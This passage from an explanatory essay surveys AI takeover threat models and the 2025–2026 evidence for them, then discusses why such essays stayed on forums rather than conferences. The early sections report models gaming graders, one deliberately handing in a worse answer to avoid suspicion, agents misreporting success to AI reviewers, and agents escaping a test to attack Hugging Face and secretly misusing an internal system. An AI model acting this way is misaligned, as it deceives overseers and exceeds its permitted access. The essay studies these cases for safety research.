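| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 times |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the fake documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Better grading would probably produce better behaviour as long as there is a grader, but Cotra was worried about what such a model would do once nobody could grade it properly.

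The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained in reward hacking shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Anthropic had found in November 2025 that learning to cheat could spread to other behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. According to Rogero, training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it would not learn to disobey. Nobody fully understands why this works, and it has known gaps.

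This is the best evidence so far for the training game, and it bears directly on the mechanism. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader, which is also relevant to the timing question that Christiano and Cotra left open. Højmark and colleagues limited their claims to the tasks they tested, nearly all of which involved coding. Their method can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that earns reward to protect another goal, a distinction Ngo and his co-authors had drawn. A broken promise in a coding exercise also doesn't show whether such a model could or would take over.

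The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original, but anyone can rerun it, which outsiders can't do with o3's checkpoints.

### Why the trait might spread

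In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for studying why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* uses the framework to describe the pressures of training as quantities that researchers can measure. Most earlier discussion, including the forum essays, was qualitative.

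*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, shows how such a calculation can work. It borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In a simple version, a trait becomes more common at a rate equal to the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. If a fraction *p* of a model's responses have the trait, this is

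*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Suppose 20% of responses flatter the user and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. The rate is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048, so flattery rises by about five percentage points per unit of training. The flattery doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In one experiment, the researchers trained a very simple policy with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and gave some actions an irrelevant trait. The trait spread when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and declined when it tended to accompany low-quality ones, closely following the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. The factor *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.2 × 0.8, also makes it hard for training to push an almost always honest model towards lying.

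Van der Weij and his co-authors predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, contains a similar hypothesis. As a simpler illustration, suppose a model can do well on each kind of task either through a habit that works only on that kind or through reward-seeking, which works on all of them. Reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times rarer than each habit. The developer has enough computing power for 20 rounds of training, spread evenly over the kinds of task, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task.

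| Kinds of task | Doublings for each narrow habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with each habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10,000 times rarer |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 10 times rarer |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | about 3 times as common |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | about 26 times as common |

The prediction is worrying if it is right, because developers want varied training to produce models that cope with new situations. But trying to do what the user wants would also work everywhere and get all 20 doublings, and it probably starts out much more common than reward-seeking. Variety can explain why a general motive would replace a collection of narrow tricks, but which general motive develops depends on how often the grader rewards something the user would not want. This is the same problem as Cotra's mistaken raters.

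### Acting differently under test

Bostrom, Christiano and Cotra argued that good behaviour in tests might prove little. By 2026 some models clearly recognised tests. Højmark and colleagues hid the grader's preferences in training documents rather than stating them in the prompt, partly because a model that reads them there may suspect it is being tested. In one example, a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

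Anthropic found stronger evidence by looking inside its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding pattern inside a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it was using what it knew about the grader. A version of Claude Mythos deliberately handed in a worse answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

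A sceptic has good reason to ask how much such findings prove. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in October for *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took eight properties from published threat models, including Cotra's essay and the paper by Ngo and his co-authors. Three of the researchers then scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced a result that would hold outside the experiment. They also worked out how the ratings would change under stricter or more lenient scoring.

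| Property | Studies | Rating | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | weakly plausible | weakly plausible | highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | weakly plausible | speculative | highly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation | 1 or 2 each | weakly plausible | speculative | weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | speculative | speculative | weakly plausible |
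| Situational awareness | 6 | weakly implausible | highly implausible | weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means the evidence supports the claim but has serious weaknesses. It isn't an estimate of probability. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues noted that researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. They also favoured influential studies, so their sample probably over-represents striking positive results.

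Their method is also harsh because it gives a property with seven weak studies the same rating as one with a single weak study, though several studies with different flaws are better evidence than one. The review covers only systems released up to mid-2025. A common complaint in the review is that experimenters came close to telling the models to deceive, which Højmark and his co-authors avoided.

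The low rating for situational awareness has held up worst. It rests largely on a 2025 study in which models failed tests of whether they understood their own circumstances, and on the worry that a model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it. Memorisation doesn't explain the results of the 2026 experiment on Fable 5. But a model that knows about a grader won't necessarily behave worse without one. The best-known study of this found that models acted differently when they thought nobody was monitoring them, but the difference was much smaller when the experimenters removed explicit information about the threat to the models' values.

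### Seeking influence

The laboratory evidence that AI systems seek power is thin. One of the two studies of self-preservation placed 16 models in invented crises where they could keep pursuing their goal only by doing something harmful. Many did, but Uuk and colleagues pointed out that the models might have been solving the puzzle they were given or playing a role. Of the two studies on whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running, one found some ability and the other found that models still fell short.

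In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of cybersecurity skills. This incident is harder to dismiss as an experimenter's invention. Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk investigated it for METR. According to Rogero, the agents got out onto the internet and coordinated attacks on Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests.

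According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had earlier misused one of the company's internal systems for over two months. They first used it to coordinate and later had administrator privileges. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate.

This supports Cotra's claim that a system pursuing reward may try to gain control over whatever determines it. It is also some evidence against an old objection to *What failure looks like*, that AI systems would struggle to coordinate. But these agents all came from one company, which probably made coordination easier.

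The incident is much weaker evidence of influence-seeking in Christiano's sense, because the agents seem to have been aiming only to do well on a test. Breaking into computers was also the skill being tested, and the agents used it on the wrong target. The incident shows that agents can coordinate for weeks without their developer noticing, but these agents don't seem to have tried to keep control of anything once it no longer affected their scores.

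### Losing control by small steps

Researchers have tested gradual loss of control least of all. Uuk and colleagues looked only at systems that resist control, and left out cases where people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. The experiments described above follow a model for hours or days. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens to wages, culture and government over years, so these results aren't evidence about its mechanism or its scale. Better evidence would come from studying institutions, for example by checking whether a company that has automated a department can still overrule it.

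Delegation within a single research project is easier to observe. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, often leaves AI agents to work for long periods on difficult tasks and has other AIs review the results. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reported that agents sometimes convinced the reviewers they had achieved something when they hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could look better than runs that made more progress. He found AI work least trustworthy in open-ended research, and he expects people to hand nearly all safety research over to AI once it is capable enough.

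### How misaligned are current models?

Greenblatt mostly described two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They stopped early and said they had finished, skipped the parts of a task where failure would show, and played down problems. He wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. He thought the models were seeking *apparent* success, and blamed training that rewards work for looking good when its quality is hard to check.

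He said Anthropic's models did not tell him clear, deliberate lies. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He saw no sign of coherent hidden goals or intentional sabotage, and suspected the problems came from a jumble of habits that training had rewarded. He acknowledged that he used the models in an unusual way and expected far fewer problems for someone working closely with one on ordinary programming.

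Much of this evidence fits the milder reading, that current models mostly do what people ask and that their failures are narrow, caused by the test, or copied from human writing. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison with 1970s research on ape language, in which scientists saw human abilities in behaviour that had simpler explanations. The comparison is a fair warning against reading too much into any single transcript in which a model appears to plot.

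Imitation of human writing alone explains the o3 results less well. The early and late checkpoints came from the same run and had learned from the same human writing, yet the late one focused much more on its grader. Reinforcement learning is the obvious cause. A failure can also do damage without coming from a coherent plan. Hugging Face suffered a real attack, whether or not the agents had such a plan.

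Greenblatt's view falls between these two. He thought today's problems could lead to the takeovers in Cotra's essay and Christiano's 2021 story if models came to pursue apparent success over longer periods and on a larger scale. He also thought companies had strong commercial reasons to fix the visible part of these problems. For tasks as hard for future models as his were for today's, he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the quality of the work.

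## Why the essays fit no conference

The experiment on OpenAI's o3 has the features that machine-learning conferences select for: a new method, several models to try it on, and numerical results that could have come out differently. Cotra's essay, which made the claim that the experiment tested, has none of these. Conference rules explain much of why essays like hers stayed on forums, though some writers may not have wanted to publish at a conference anyway.

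### What reviewers look for

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers to judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality means the work is technically sound and complete, and supports its claims with theory, experiments or something similar. A clear paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. Significance depends partly on whether other people will use the ideas and partly on whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work. Originality can come from a new insight into an existing method as well as from a new method.

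The other two conferences ask for much the same. ICML says its main track emphasises original research and novel results. In its guide, ICLR has for some years asked reviewers whether a paper supports its claims and adds valuable knowledge to the field, though it notes that a paper can do this without beating the best existing score.

Conference review doesn't ban conceptual work, but it assumes that reviewers have something to check. Suppose a researcher submits a new way of detecting when language models lie. Reviewers can ask how often it works and compare it with the best earlier detector, called the *baseline*. If the new detector catches 80% of lies and the old one caught 70%, the paper has a result.

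Cotra concluded that a takeover is more likely than not under her three assumptions. A reviewer can't run Magma's training process, and there is no set of threat models with known outcomes to compare hers against. The reviewer can only judge whether each step sounds plausible, so two competent reviewers could disagree completely and neither could show where the other went wrong.

NeurIPS also lets authors choose a contribution type, and the closest fit for these essays is "Concept & Feasibility". This type is for ideas too big to validate in one paper, and conceptual arguments can count as part of the support. But the claims must still be strongly supported, the bar for novelty and significance is high, and the guidance is written for papers that contain some evaluations. Christiano wrote in 2019 that none of his concerns was new, which would weaken a submission's case for novelty.

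The argument itself did not keep these essays out of conferences. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" was accepted to ICLR's main track in 2024, after Ngo and his co-authors had added evidence and removed most of the drama.

Conferences also need reviewers who can judge the essays. They recruit many reviewers from the researchers who submit papers, most of whom have never followed the forum debates about AI takeover.

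### How conference authors rated the arguments

There is a little evidence about how researchers who publish at conferences view these arguments. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory AI safety materials to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

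Jacob Steinhardt's blog post series *More Is Different for AI* ranked first on the three measures combined. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the future of AI ranked next, roughly level with an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell followed. Cotra's piece ranked second from last, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's ranked last.

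The participants did not see some of the best-known essays, so this result can't be taken as a verdict on them. Cotra's entry was *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a short introduction from 2021, not her takeover essay. Christiano's was a 2019 talk about current alignment research, not *What failure looks like*. Carlsmith's was a talk based on his long report about power-seeking AI. One person in the discussion expected Cotra's takeover essay to do little better than Carlsmith's talk, since it argued in a similar way. Gates was more curious about Ngo's paper, because Ngo had written it for machine-learning researchers.

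The written complaints are more useful than the ranking. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they asked for empirical evidence and for realism instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears. Removing everything they objected to would turn an essay into something close to an ordinary conference paper.

Twenty-eight people is a small sample, and they were rating introductory reading, not deciding what to accept. Liking a piece also differs from being persuaded by it. As one commenter pointed out, an article that had nothing to do with AI risk could have won, and Steinhardt's winning series spends little time on the subject. Gates's own talk was among the materials, and the participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey. (Gates doubted that this made much difference, since they seemed happy to criticise.)

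Another commenter suspected that whether readers call an argument deep or speculative depends largely on whether it comes from someone they respect or a stranger. He suggested repeating the survey with the authors' names swapped. Conferences already hide names from reviewers, which would help an unknown author if the commenter was right, but wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

### Position papers

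For most of the period, computer science had few places to publish a paper that mainly argued for a view. *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (2023), by a researcher in computer graphics and vision, complained that people in those fields had plenty of opinions about where research was going but aired them on social media and in other separate channels, so the discussion never reached the whole field. Other sciences had letters, perspectives and similar formats, and the essay proposed adding peer-reviewed position papers to the main computer science conferences and journals.

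ICML opened a position-paper track for its 2024 conference, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Christiano's 2019 essay, both stories from 2021, Yudkowsky's list and Cotra's essay all appeared before either track opened.

In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) asked for a clearly stated position on a machine-learning topic, such as a case for or against a research priority. In *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2024) explained that research papers report advances already made, while position papers argue about what should be done.

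The rules have since become stricter. For 2026, ICML requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". Authors must state it in the title and answer at least one serious opposing view in the main text. Reviewers don't have to agree with the position, but they also look for plausible steps that particular people could take.

NeurIPS asks for a central claim that can be stated in fewer than three sentences. It accepts many kinds of argument, including ones that use methods from other disciplines, but claims about machine-learning systems must rest on technical research, however urgent the subject. Authors get nine pages and must remove their names. They must write the paper substantially themselves, using AI only for light changes such as copy-editing.

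Some of the essays would come closer to meeting these rules than others. Cotra's title states a position and implies a recommendation, which is to find countermeasures. Yudkowsky's central claim would easily fit in three sentences, but in 2022 he gave readers almost nothing to do. *What failure looks like* makes no recommendation. A threat model describes what may happen, so its author must add a recommendation to make it a position paper, as Kulveit and his co-authors did for ICML in 2025.

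The demand for falsifiable positions also pushes authors towards the middle steps of a threat model and away from the outcome it predicts. A claim about which behaviour a training method rewards is much easier to test than a claim that AI will take over, which is hard to refute in the time reviewers have. This shift may be healthy, but most of these authors wrote because of the predicted outcome.

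The NeurIPS position paper track has also been difficult to get into. In its first year it received 657 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 left after withdrawals and early rejections, or about 8% (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, according to figures collected in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025).

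The low figure was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to give a few papers a great deal of attention. They told rejected authors with high scores that they were in good company. The organisers also had trouble finding reviewers. Some dropped out, others were unsure what a position paper should look like, and the organisers needed so many emergency replacements that they missed their deadlines and advised authors to prepare to submit elsewhere. Many people thought the selection had been biased against technical topics. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) promised a timetable and acceptance standards closer to those of its other tracks, and a broader range of papers.

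### Philosophy journals and a safety conference

Philosophy journals publish arguments from stated premises without expecting a baseline, and their referees are used to judging whether a conclusion follows. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms, a threat model in the sense used here, went through ordinary academic review and appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

An essay like Cotra's is difficult to place because much of it depends on how training works. A philosopher can see that "training rewards deception" doesn't entail "training will produce a deceptive model", but estimating how often the second follows from the first requires knowing how gradient descent behaves. Recasting the essay as a conditional argument would leave that estimate to others, although it is what Cotra and her critics mostly disagreed about.

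The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The conference brings together computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists and people who work on policy, so its reviewers are more likely than ICML's to find a threat model worth discussing. But it is very new, and a paper there helps a machine-learning researcher's career less than one at NeurIPS.

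### arXiv

Most machine-learning papers appear first on arXiv, a server that publishes work without peer review. The essays could still be turned away there, because volunteer moderators screen submissions. According to *Policies for specific content types*, they typically reject opinion pieces and proposals for future research. For years, though, they accepted some position papers at their discretion.

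In October 2025 arXiv largely withdrew that discretion in computer science. Its announcement, *Attention Authors*, said that a position paper or literature review must be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before the author submits it to arXiv. Review at a conference workshop generally isn't enough. 404 Media quoted arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. Literature reviews were a bigger problem than position papers, with hundreds arriving each month.

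The Decoder noted that the rule exempts research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology. A moderator could reasonably treat *Gradual Disempowerment* as research on how AI affects society or as a position paper that needs a conference's approval first. Cotra's essay would have a weaker claim to the exemption because it is mostly about how a training process would shape a model.

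The rule also reverses the usual order, in which a paper appears on arXiv before it is presented at a conference. Ngo and his co-authors posted their paper on arXiv long before they presented it at ICLR. If the present rule had applied then and moderators had called theirs a position paper, most readers would have had to wait for the conference or find the paper elsewhere.

A second restriction came in October 2026, when arXiv began limiting each person, as a stopgap, to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, against 20,569 two years earlier, and that they had generated almost 9,000 support requests. AI had removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, pointed out that rejected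 submissions count towards the total, so an author who guesses wrongly about whether a piece qualifies loses half the month's allowance.

arXiv's rules on replies matter more than the cap, which hardly affects someone who writes one long essay a year. With rare exceptions, arXiv accepts short papers commenting on another work only if that work is already on the site, and each author gets one comment per paper. Further exchanges have to go into new versions of the same documents. Christiano could not have used this format for his answer to Yudkowsky's list, because the list was on a forum, and Kosoy could not have used it for her review of Christiano's answer for the same reason.

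### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal announced in 2026, is meant for papers that deserve closer checking than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine-learning conference. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. Christiano is one of its seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers.

The journal asks for a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Conferences usually prefer nearly the opposite. The editors decline benchmark papers without review, as well as tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

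The editors also decline "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution", so a forum essay must make such a contribution to get past their first look. Papers that pass are judged on correctness, insight into intelligent systems, and whether they are the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

Cotra's essay would have a reasonable chance of reaching reviewers. Its argument doesn't depend on any particular model, since Alex is hypothetical. It also states its assumptions and is precise enough for critics to say where it might fail. It would have more trouble with correctness, because the journal wants serious caveats to be prominent, in the abstract if necessary, and Cotra put the distinction between what training rewards and what it produces in a footnote. Reviewers would probably make her move that distinction to the front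 and then ask what supports "more likely than not."

*What failure looks like* would probably fail peer review as it stands. Part I is largely about companies, regulators and voters, and the journal says it is currently unlikely to review work on the societal impacts of AI. Part II is closer to its scope, but Christiano didn't define influence-seeking precisely enough to keep careful readers from misunderstanding it, and he gave no condition under which training would fail to produce it. A narrower paper might do better, such as one proving when choosing the highest-scoring option stops being useful. That paper would be stronger, but it would leave out most of what made people read the essay.

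Early on, someone asked the journal's founders whether they would publish very speculative philosophy that tries to make progress on questions even its author finds unclear. One founder replied that publishing in fields with less objective criteria is risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight reputation for lacking rigor could hurt it. He added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and he invited people to send examples of papers it should include.

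The journal plans to pay reviewers because they are in short supply. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, and twice that for an excellent review. If Cotra's essay came to 40 pages in the journal's format, an ordinary review would earn $900 and an excellent one $1,800, before any bonus for speed. Researchers can also nominate themselves to review a paper that interests them, much as forum commenters do. For each accepted paper, one reviewer then writes a public abstract explaining its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it, so that readers learn more than that it was accepted.

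The journal requires submissions to be on arXiv or a similar server already. Under arXiv's 2025 rule, a computer-science position paper can't be posted there until a journal or conference has accepted it, so an author could be unable to meet both requirements. The journal allows exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate server won't take, if the author explains this to the editor.

The founders first said submissions would open in April 2026 at the earliest. When they announced the editorial board later in the year, they were still inviting only selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

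### Commissioned review

An author can also get expert criticism without a journal or conference. Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, which asked a range of people to review the draft and published the reviews that reviewers agreed to make public.

The report was easier to review than most forum essays because Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument is about whether certain AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

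| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% | 14% |
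| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who disagrees with a number can replace it and see how the total changes. Giving the third premise 80% instead of 40%, and keeping the rest, results in about 10%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own total to above 10%.

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about the risk. Soares put it above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at about 0.00002%. At a conference, reviews this far apart would have led to a rejection or an average score that was hard to interpret. Here, readers could compare the reviewers' answers premise by premise and read Carlsmith's replies.

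Soares has argued against treating the danger as a long chain of conditions. If disaster can happen in several ways, one chain leaves out the others, and multiplying modest-sounding probabilities for every step gives a small total. Carlsmith's method makes it easy to see which step people dispute, but the choice of steps can still bias the answer.

Commissioned review is also less independent than conference review. Open Philanthropy employed the author and chose the reviewers, although it published reviews by some who thought he was badly wrong. The reviewers could not block the report's publication. A shorter version eventually appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Thorstad was one of the book's three editors.

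### Did the authors want a conference?

Conferences may not have shut these writers out. Christiano had already published at NeurIPS by 2019 and knew how to write for it, but he chose a forum for *What failure looks like*. None of the essays mentions being rejected by a conference. That doesn't prove much, because people seldom submit work they expect to be rejected, but there is also little sign that the writers regretted where they published.

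Posting on the forum is faster than publishing at a conference. Critch and Christiano could argue about their 2021 stories straight away in the comments, while about 21 months passed between Ngo's first post and the ICLR presentation. *Gradual Disempowerment* was quicker, but it still took six months to get from its first version to ICML. A forum author can also reach most of the people who work on alignment at once, without first explaining to a reviewer why the subject matters.

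Yudkowsky probably valued editorial freedom most, since any reviewer would have asked him to reorganise his list and cut the section on his colleagues' failings. Cotra wanted room to follow one imaginary company through many objections, and a nine-page conference paper would have been too short for that.

Both explanations fit the essays of 2019 to 2022. The writers had good reasons to prefer a forum, and the conferences had no suitable track. Later cases make the two explanations easier to tell apart. By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, ICML had run a position track for a year, and the *AI 2027* team had code and forecasts that they could have written up as a paper. Instead, they published it all on their own website, under their own names, with two endings.

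## How the essays gained influence without formal publication

*AI 2027* reached the vice president of the United States within weeks, without appearing in a journal or at a conference. The older essays spread more slowly, mostly among people who already worked on alignment or were learning to. These readers taught and cited the essays and used them to decide what to work on.

### Courses and calls for research

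Richard Ngo's curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to the field, assigned Christiano's *What failure looks like* in its week on threat models. Many people who later worked on alignment therefore encountered its two stories early in their training. The assignment suggests that Ngo found the essay useful, but it doesn't show that students believed it. Conference researchers surveyed by Gates and Burns received similar introductory material, and many were unimpressed.

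The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked for new threat models in a call for research titled *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*. It cited Cotra's 2022 essay as an example of how to do such work, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. The institute did not endorse her conclusion, and said it was just as interested in careful arguments against these risks.

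Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra and paid for Carlsmith's report, had more money to give and closer ties to the essays. But Cotra's colleagues who decided on grants could hear her argument directly, so it is hard to say what the published essay added.

### How DeepMind's safety team used the essays

Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, gave his personal views on threat models in a set of slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. He argued that researchers need a development model so that their solutions apply to real systems, and a risk model to help them find solutions. He thought the field didn't yet have compelling examples of either.

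His team spent part of 2022 looking for some. In August, about two months after Yudkowsky published his list, the team posted its opinions on the list's arguments. Team member Victoria Krakovna included that post in her collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), along with two posts from November, *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) and a shorter companion, *Clarifying AI X-risk*.

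The team reviewed ten threat models, seven of which came from forum posts. It sorted them by the technical fault that makes an AI misaligned and by the path from that fault to catastrophe. The two faults are *specification gaming*, where the system exploits mistakes in its rewards, and *goal misgeneralisation*, where it learns the wrong goal from correct rewards, as the coin-game agent did. The path is either power-seeking by misaligned AI or the combined effect of many systems.

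| Technical fault | Path to catastrophe | Threat models |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Power-seeking | Carlsmith's report; Part II of *What failure looks like*; Cotra's essay; Ngo's August 2022 post; a new one by Shah |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Power-seeking | Soares on the sharp left turn; Hubinger on deceptive alignment |
| Specification gaming | Power-seeking | A paper by Cohen and colleagues on AIs that tamper with their own reward |
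| Specification gaming | Many systems interacting | Part I of *What failure looks like*; Critch's production web |

The team then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They agreed that developers could probably reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, with large models that learn from human feedback. They also agreed that the danger came from both faults, but somewhat more from goal misgeneralisation. In their model, a system that plans and seeks power emerges mainly during training on human feedback. It hides its aims, and the people in charge fail to understand the warning signs. The team said Cotra's was the existing threat model closest to its own.

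This is the clearest case of a laboratory team adopting something like one of the essays' arguments. It is weaker evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind, because Cotra based her story on training methods that DeepMind's researchers already knew well.

The team wanted its review to help it come up with alignment projects and choose between them, and it warned readers that its lists of strengths and weaknesses were not overall verdicts. It criticised Carlsmith's report for including little about how people would come to build the dangerous systems, which made it hard to derive research questions. It liked Ngo's post for describing a specific deep-learning system that experiments could address. Soares's essay relied heavily on an analogy with human intelligence, but it offered a useful test for any alignment method, which is whether it would keep working as the system became much more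 capable. The team credited Cotra with clear assumptions and a detailed mechanism, but found the essay long and some details unnecessary, such as the release of so many copies of Alex at once.

Michael Cohen, whose paper was in the review, objected to one of the review's criticisms. He thought it was a strength that his argument didn't depend on how developers build the AI. One of the reviewers agreed, but said it was also a weakness for a team trying to generate projects.

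The *Threat Model Literature Review* acknowledges that Christiano's later comments suggest he had power-seeking in mind in Part I too. The team analysed Part I without it anyway, partly to make it more distinct from the other threat models and partly because many people remembered it that way. The review then listed as a weakness that, without power-seeking, people might well be able to fix their proxies. It had turned a common misreading into a separate threat model that was less convincing than what Christiano had meant.

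*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written by a research intern at the organisation EffiSciences, called the classification inadequate because some technical causes needed finer distinctions.

In Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) divided the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on technical approaches to the first two. Critch's production web would fall mostly under structural risks, so the plan does less to address it. Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Zachary Kenton had all worked on *Clarifying AI X-risk*, so the essays could plausibly have influenced the plan through them. But this team also did its own research on misalignment, and would probably have included misalignment in the plan even without Christiano's and Cotra's posts.

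### Had the essays produced agreement?

The DeepMind team concluded that alignment researchers agreed more about the source of the danger than their arguments suggested, though they still disagreed about how hard the problem was and what would count as solving it. An earlier survey seems to suggest the opposite.

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They published a summary the next year as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

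- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Several AIs that seek influence cause a catastrophic failure, as in Part II of *What failure looks like*.
- AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future, as in Part I.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

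The researchers also included an "other scenarios" option. They had chosen the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, and two of them came from Christiano's essay, a forum post that was only 17 months old. This is good evidence that the essay was widely known in the field.

Respondents still disagreed about which scenarios were likely. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". At least one respondent gave each option 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options. Respondents also had low confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty of a dice roll).

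Another result makes the disagreement look less deep. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, although the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. This can happen when people agree that the danger is misaligned AI taking control but disagree about how it would happen. Suppose three researchers each give 40% to a different one of these scenarios and 5% to each of the other two. The median for each scenario is then 5%, even though each researcher's total for the three scenarios is 50%.

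That partly reconciles the survey with DeepMind's conclusion. The DeepMind team compared only accounts of misaligned AI and looked for what they had in common, while survey respondents had to choose between versions, which included war and misuse. Another difference is that DeepMind's consensus was among colleagues who had talked it through.

About 69% of respondents said they now considered the *Superintelligence* scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Christiano's essay may have contributed, but the survey had no question about why people had changed their minds. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that some respondents may have found Bostrom's premises as plausible as before but come to expect another disaster to happen first.

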